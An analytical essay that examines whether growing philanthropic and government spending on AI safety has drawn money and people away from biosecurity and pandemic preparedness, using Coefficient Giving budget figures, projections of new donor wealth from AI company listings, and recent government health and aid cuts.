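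Evidence from training programmes suggests that many people in AI safety would otherwise be writing software. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS began as a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, and its first group had five fellows. It now runs several groups a year with around 100 fellows each. It admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so it has little need to recruit people away from work on pandemics. Some of the applicants it rejects might be suited to that work, such as managing a respirator stockpile.

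Nobody knows whether careers have moved from pandemics to AI. 80,000 Hours' decision could plausibly cause a future shortage of people in biosecurity, but nobody has measured one.

### Coefficient Giving's budgets

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is a better test because it funds both problems and publishes totals. The yearly amounts in the table come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The shares are rough because it gives its overall total only as a round number. It directed just over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 per cent above the year before, which implies about $670 million in 2024. It was on track for $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

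| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |
| AI as a share of all giving | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Biosecurity as a share of all giving | 4.5% | 6.5% | At least 7.5% |
| Everything else | $470 million | $580 million | Up to $850 million |

Funding for biosecurity grew slightly faster than funding for AI in 2025. The 2026 figures are harder to compare because the AI figure is a forecast for the whole year, while the biosecurity figure stops around September. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would pass $200 million by December, and AI would get about five times as much, a slightly lower ratio than in 2025. Biosecurity funding has therefore not fallen during AI's rapid growth, either in dollars or as a share of the total.

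Shares can mislead. The rest of the portfolio, which covers global health, farm animals and other causes, fell from about 70 per cent of the total to perhaps 42 per cent in two years, even though the amount it received rose. Grants to improve the lives of people and farm animals came to over $400 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

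Some of these figures could be inaccurate. The AI row covers technical safety, security and bringing people into the field, so it may leave out grants for AI policy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith in late August that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025. The total for 2026 may therefore be well above $2 billion, which would lower AI's share. A commitment made in one year can also pay for several years of work.

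AI grants have become very large compared with biosecurity grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about as much as the biosecurity team had given so far that year. In August alone, AI commitments came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Some of the older totals used to compare the two fields now understate the funding for both. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit as much to AI safety in 2026 as 80,000 Hours' upper estimate for the whole field. Its biosecurity grants already exceed the $100 million a year that 80,000 Hours thought went to the most targeted work.

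### The years before 2024

The case for displacement is stronger for an earlier period. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruist funders gave about $40 million each to AI and biosecurity in 2019. In 2024, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than four times that amount to AI but only $30 million to biosecurity, and inflation had made each dollar worth less.

The two years are not quite comparable, because the 2019 figures include other donors. A few large grants can also move the total for a small programme. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, lists its grants publicly in *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*. One grant of $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks makes up more than a third of the money listed there for 2024. If two grants of that size had been made the following January instead of in November, funding would have appeared to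 collapse in 2024.

The nine grants that the same record lists for 2024 add up to $17 million, far less than the $30 million that Coefficient Giving reports. This is partly because the organisation's public database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, as *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) explains. Those donors supplied about 15 per cent of the total in 2024. Grants also appear late or not at all, so anyone who adds up the public record could easily mistake a delay in publishing for a cut in funding.

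*Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the public records of several grantmakers. Its first version concluded that AI and similar priorities were drawing funding away from global health. After readers supplied figures for missing and unpublished grants, the author withdrew some of the conclusions, including the claim that overall funding was falling.

A reader then asked whether AI had crowded out pandemics within funding for catastrophic risks. The author looked quickly at Open Philanthropy's grants and found that, compared with the previous five years or so, funding had risen for AI and stayed about the same for the other risks. The author thought that if AI's gains came from anywhere, they came from causes outside catastrophic risk. Another reader found this hard to believe, because several well-known research groups on catastrophic risks had shrunk and the Future of Humanity Institute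 had closed. The author replied that the breakdown left out two other funders that supported such work.

AI funding can displace biosecurity funding even when the biosecurity budget stays flat. If Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would have doubled its biosecurity giving between 2019 and 2024 but chose AI instead, pandemic work lost tens of millions of dollars without any visible cut. Whether this happened is unknown.

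### What limited the grants

A funder that is short of good projects, or of staff to find them, can increase its AI giving without taking money from anything else. Coefficient Giving seems to have been in that position in 2024. Berger wrote that the organisation had spent too slowly on technical AI safety, mainly because it struggled to hire senior people and was disappointed by the results of earlier grants. Favaloro, who makes those grants, also blamed a lack of grantmakers, and was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Cutting the biosecurity budget would not have solved either problem.

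Money was still a constraint to some extent. Coefficient Giving tries to divide its budget so that the last dollar does about as much good in every fund, and it admits that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions". With a fixed budget, that rule should have shifted money from other funds to AI safety when research there became more productive. But the total budget rose, and nearly every fund had more to spend in 2026.

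Concern about AI may have helped to raise biosecurity funding. Coefficient Giving's 2026 request for biosecurity proposals listed viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria among the threats it wanted to prevent. It expected to give over $100 million that year and passed $150 million months before the year ended. If even a fifth of that money was given because of fear of AI-designed pathogens, that fear has added about $30 million to biosecurity funding.

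But spending more on AI now could leave less for pandemics later. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who intend to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. A dollar they spend on AI in 2026 can't pay for vaccines in 2040. Berger called it a central and open question whether to advise them to spend much faster because of AI. That tradeoff might worry someone who expects engineered pandemics to become more dangerous in the 2040s, but not someone who expects AI to settle humanity's future by 2035.

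Other donors contributed over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total. Berger says that many of them care about particular causes and that their money can't simply be moved between funds. If a donor will support only AI safety, her gift doesn't reduce the money available for work on pandemics.

The evidence suggests that Coefficient Giving has not cut biosecurity funding in favor of AI since 2024, though that funding might have grown even faster without AI.

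### Forty billion dollars a year

Much more money may become available. Employees and founders of Anthropic and OpenAI own shares they could sell if the companies go public, and many have promised to give some of that wealth away. In an interview Smith published in September 2026, Berger said this could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

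The figure rests on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the listings would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets, and Berger's figure assumes that donors spend 10 per cent of the assets each year. The calculation is simple:

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

Both numbers could easily be lower. American foundations generally have to spend only about 5 per cent of their assets a year. If the new donors spent at that rate, and the companies were worth half as much as expected, the total would be about $9 billion.

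Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that the $40 billion is a projection and that nobody has committed to it. Anthropic was still preparing its listing in November, when shares tied to AI fell sharply. Fortune (2026) cites a more cautious Forbes estimate that roughly $300 billion would reach philanthropy over several years. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so $40 billion would be about 6 per cent of that total.

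One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million a year, which would still be a huge sum for either field. It is more than twice what Coefficient Giving had given to biosecurity by September 2026. With that much new money, donors could increase support for both fields at once, and neither would be likely to lose funding to the other unless the new donors persuaded existing ones to switch fields.

Biosecurity could also lose funding. Its existing funders may leave early if they expect AI donors to take over, and the field would suffer if the listings then disappointed. Both fields would depend on the value of AI companies, so both would lose money at the same time if that value fell. Stan worries about this dependence for groups that investigate AI companies, since their income would depend on the success of the firms they examine. Respirator makers have no such conflict of interest, but a fall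 in share prices would hurt them just as much.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, may become one of the biggest donors. In October 2025, OpenAI said the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against the dangers AI creates. The announcement did not divide the money between them. Neither area closely matches either risk, since most diseases don't cause pandemics and much of AI resilience is unrelated to superintelligence. Smith reports that the foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease.

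This money can't have displaced an earlier pandemic budget, because the foundation did not have one on this scale. It isn't yet known whether pandemic work will gain more from the health programme than work on AI control will from the resilience programme when the foundation divides the $25 billion.

### When people become scarcer than money

Extra money does little without people to use it. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. It now makes a typical grant once one other person has approved the grantmaker's recommendation. In July 2026 the magazine Asterisk held a public discussion with Berger about the new wealth. One question in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* was whether there are enough capable people to use the money.

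This could create competition where there was none. Suppose ten people could each start an organisation in either field. At first donors can pay for only four new AI groups and two biosecurity groups, so four people go unfunded and neither field takes founders from the other. Then donations grow until they can fund 20 AI groups and five biosecurity groups. Now all ten people can get funding, and each one who chooses AI is lost to biosecurity. If they choose in proportion to the money, eight will go to AI and two to biosecurity, so biosecurity will have no more founders than before, despite having more than twice the money.

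Higher salaries in AI safety could make the competition worse. According to Coefficient Giving, some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. It can't match that, but it was considering higher pay for its own staff and expected to help other AI safety groups raise theirs. A good project manager at a biosecurity charity might then find that the same job in AI pays much better. Biosecurity groups are less likely to lose virologists this way, because few AI groups need them.

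The effect on pandemic work depends heavily on where new AI safety workers come from. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders for AI safety organisations, and it thinks many of the best candidates now work at the leading AI companies. An engineer who leaves one of these companies to start a safety group does not reduce the number of people working on pandemics. In the example above, ten extra founders of this kind would let both fields grow.

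Cotra's advice that generalists move to biosecurity would carry more weight if money were plentiful and organisers scarce. Staff shortages are well documented, but it is not known whether AI work is drawing staff away from biosecurity. Nobody has counted the people who have left biosecurity for AI, or turned down a biosecurity job to take one in AI. Biosecurity groups could easily find out by asking everyone who resigns or declines an offer where they are going.

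### Government budgets

Governments spend far more on pandemics than donors do, so a small percentage cut to their pandemic budgets can outweigh everything described so far. Several governments have made such cuts since 2025 and gave reasons unrelated to AI.

In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. These vaccines matter for the worst pandemics because scientists can adapt them quickly to a new virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said they did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, a claim many scientists disputed. Earlier that year President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, citing its handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments. The organisation then cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

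The British government announced in February 2025 that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Some of that aid helps poorer countries detect outbreaks. American aid fell too, and Berger told Smith that some of the work of the US aid agency, USAID, had been "catastrophically cut". Coefficient Giving says donors now have more good projects to choose from, partly because governments have reduced aid.

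Spending on the control of advanced AI is too small to explain cuts of this size. The British aid cut comes to roughly £6 billion a year, while the AI Security Institute is to get £120 million from the October 2026 package that also pays for the AI Biosecurity Lab. But ministers do not always give their real reasons, and a general enthusiasm for AI might still make them less interested in health.

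Money is most likely to move directly between AI risk and pandemic research within a science ministry's budget. Britain's science ministry funds the AI Security Institute and, through its research councils, studies of viruses and vaccines. If the ministry's total budget stays fixed while the institute grows, spending on something else must fall. Researchers could check whether infectious disease research lost money this way by tracking the ministry's spending on it over several budgets and asking officials what they would have funded if the institute had not grown.

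Until somebody does that, it will be unclear whether small shifts have happened within government, but AI safety has almost certainly not caused the large cuts. The vaccine projects that the US health department ended were worth about twice as much as all the biosecurity grants Coefficient Giving reported from January 2024 to September 2026.
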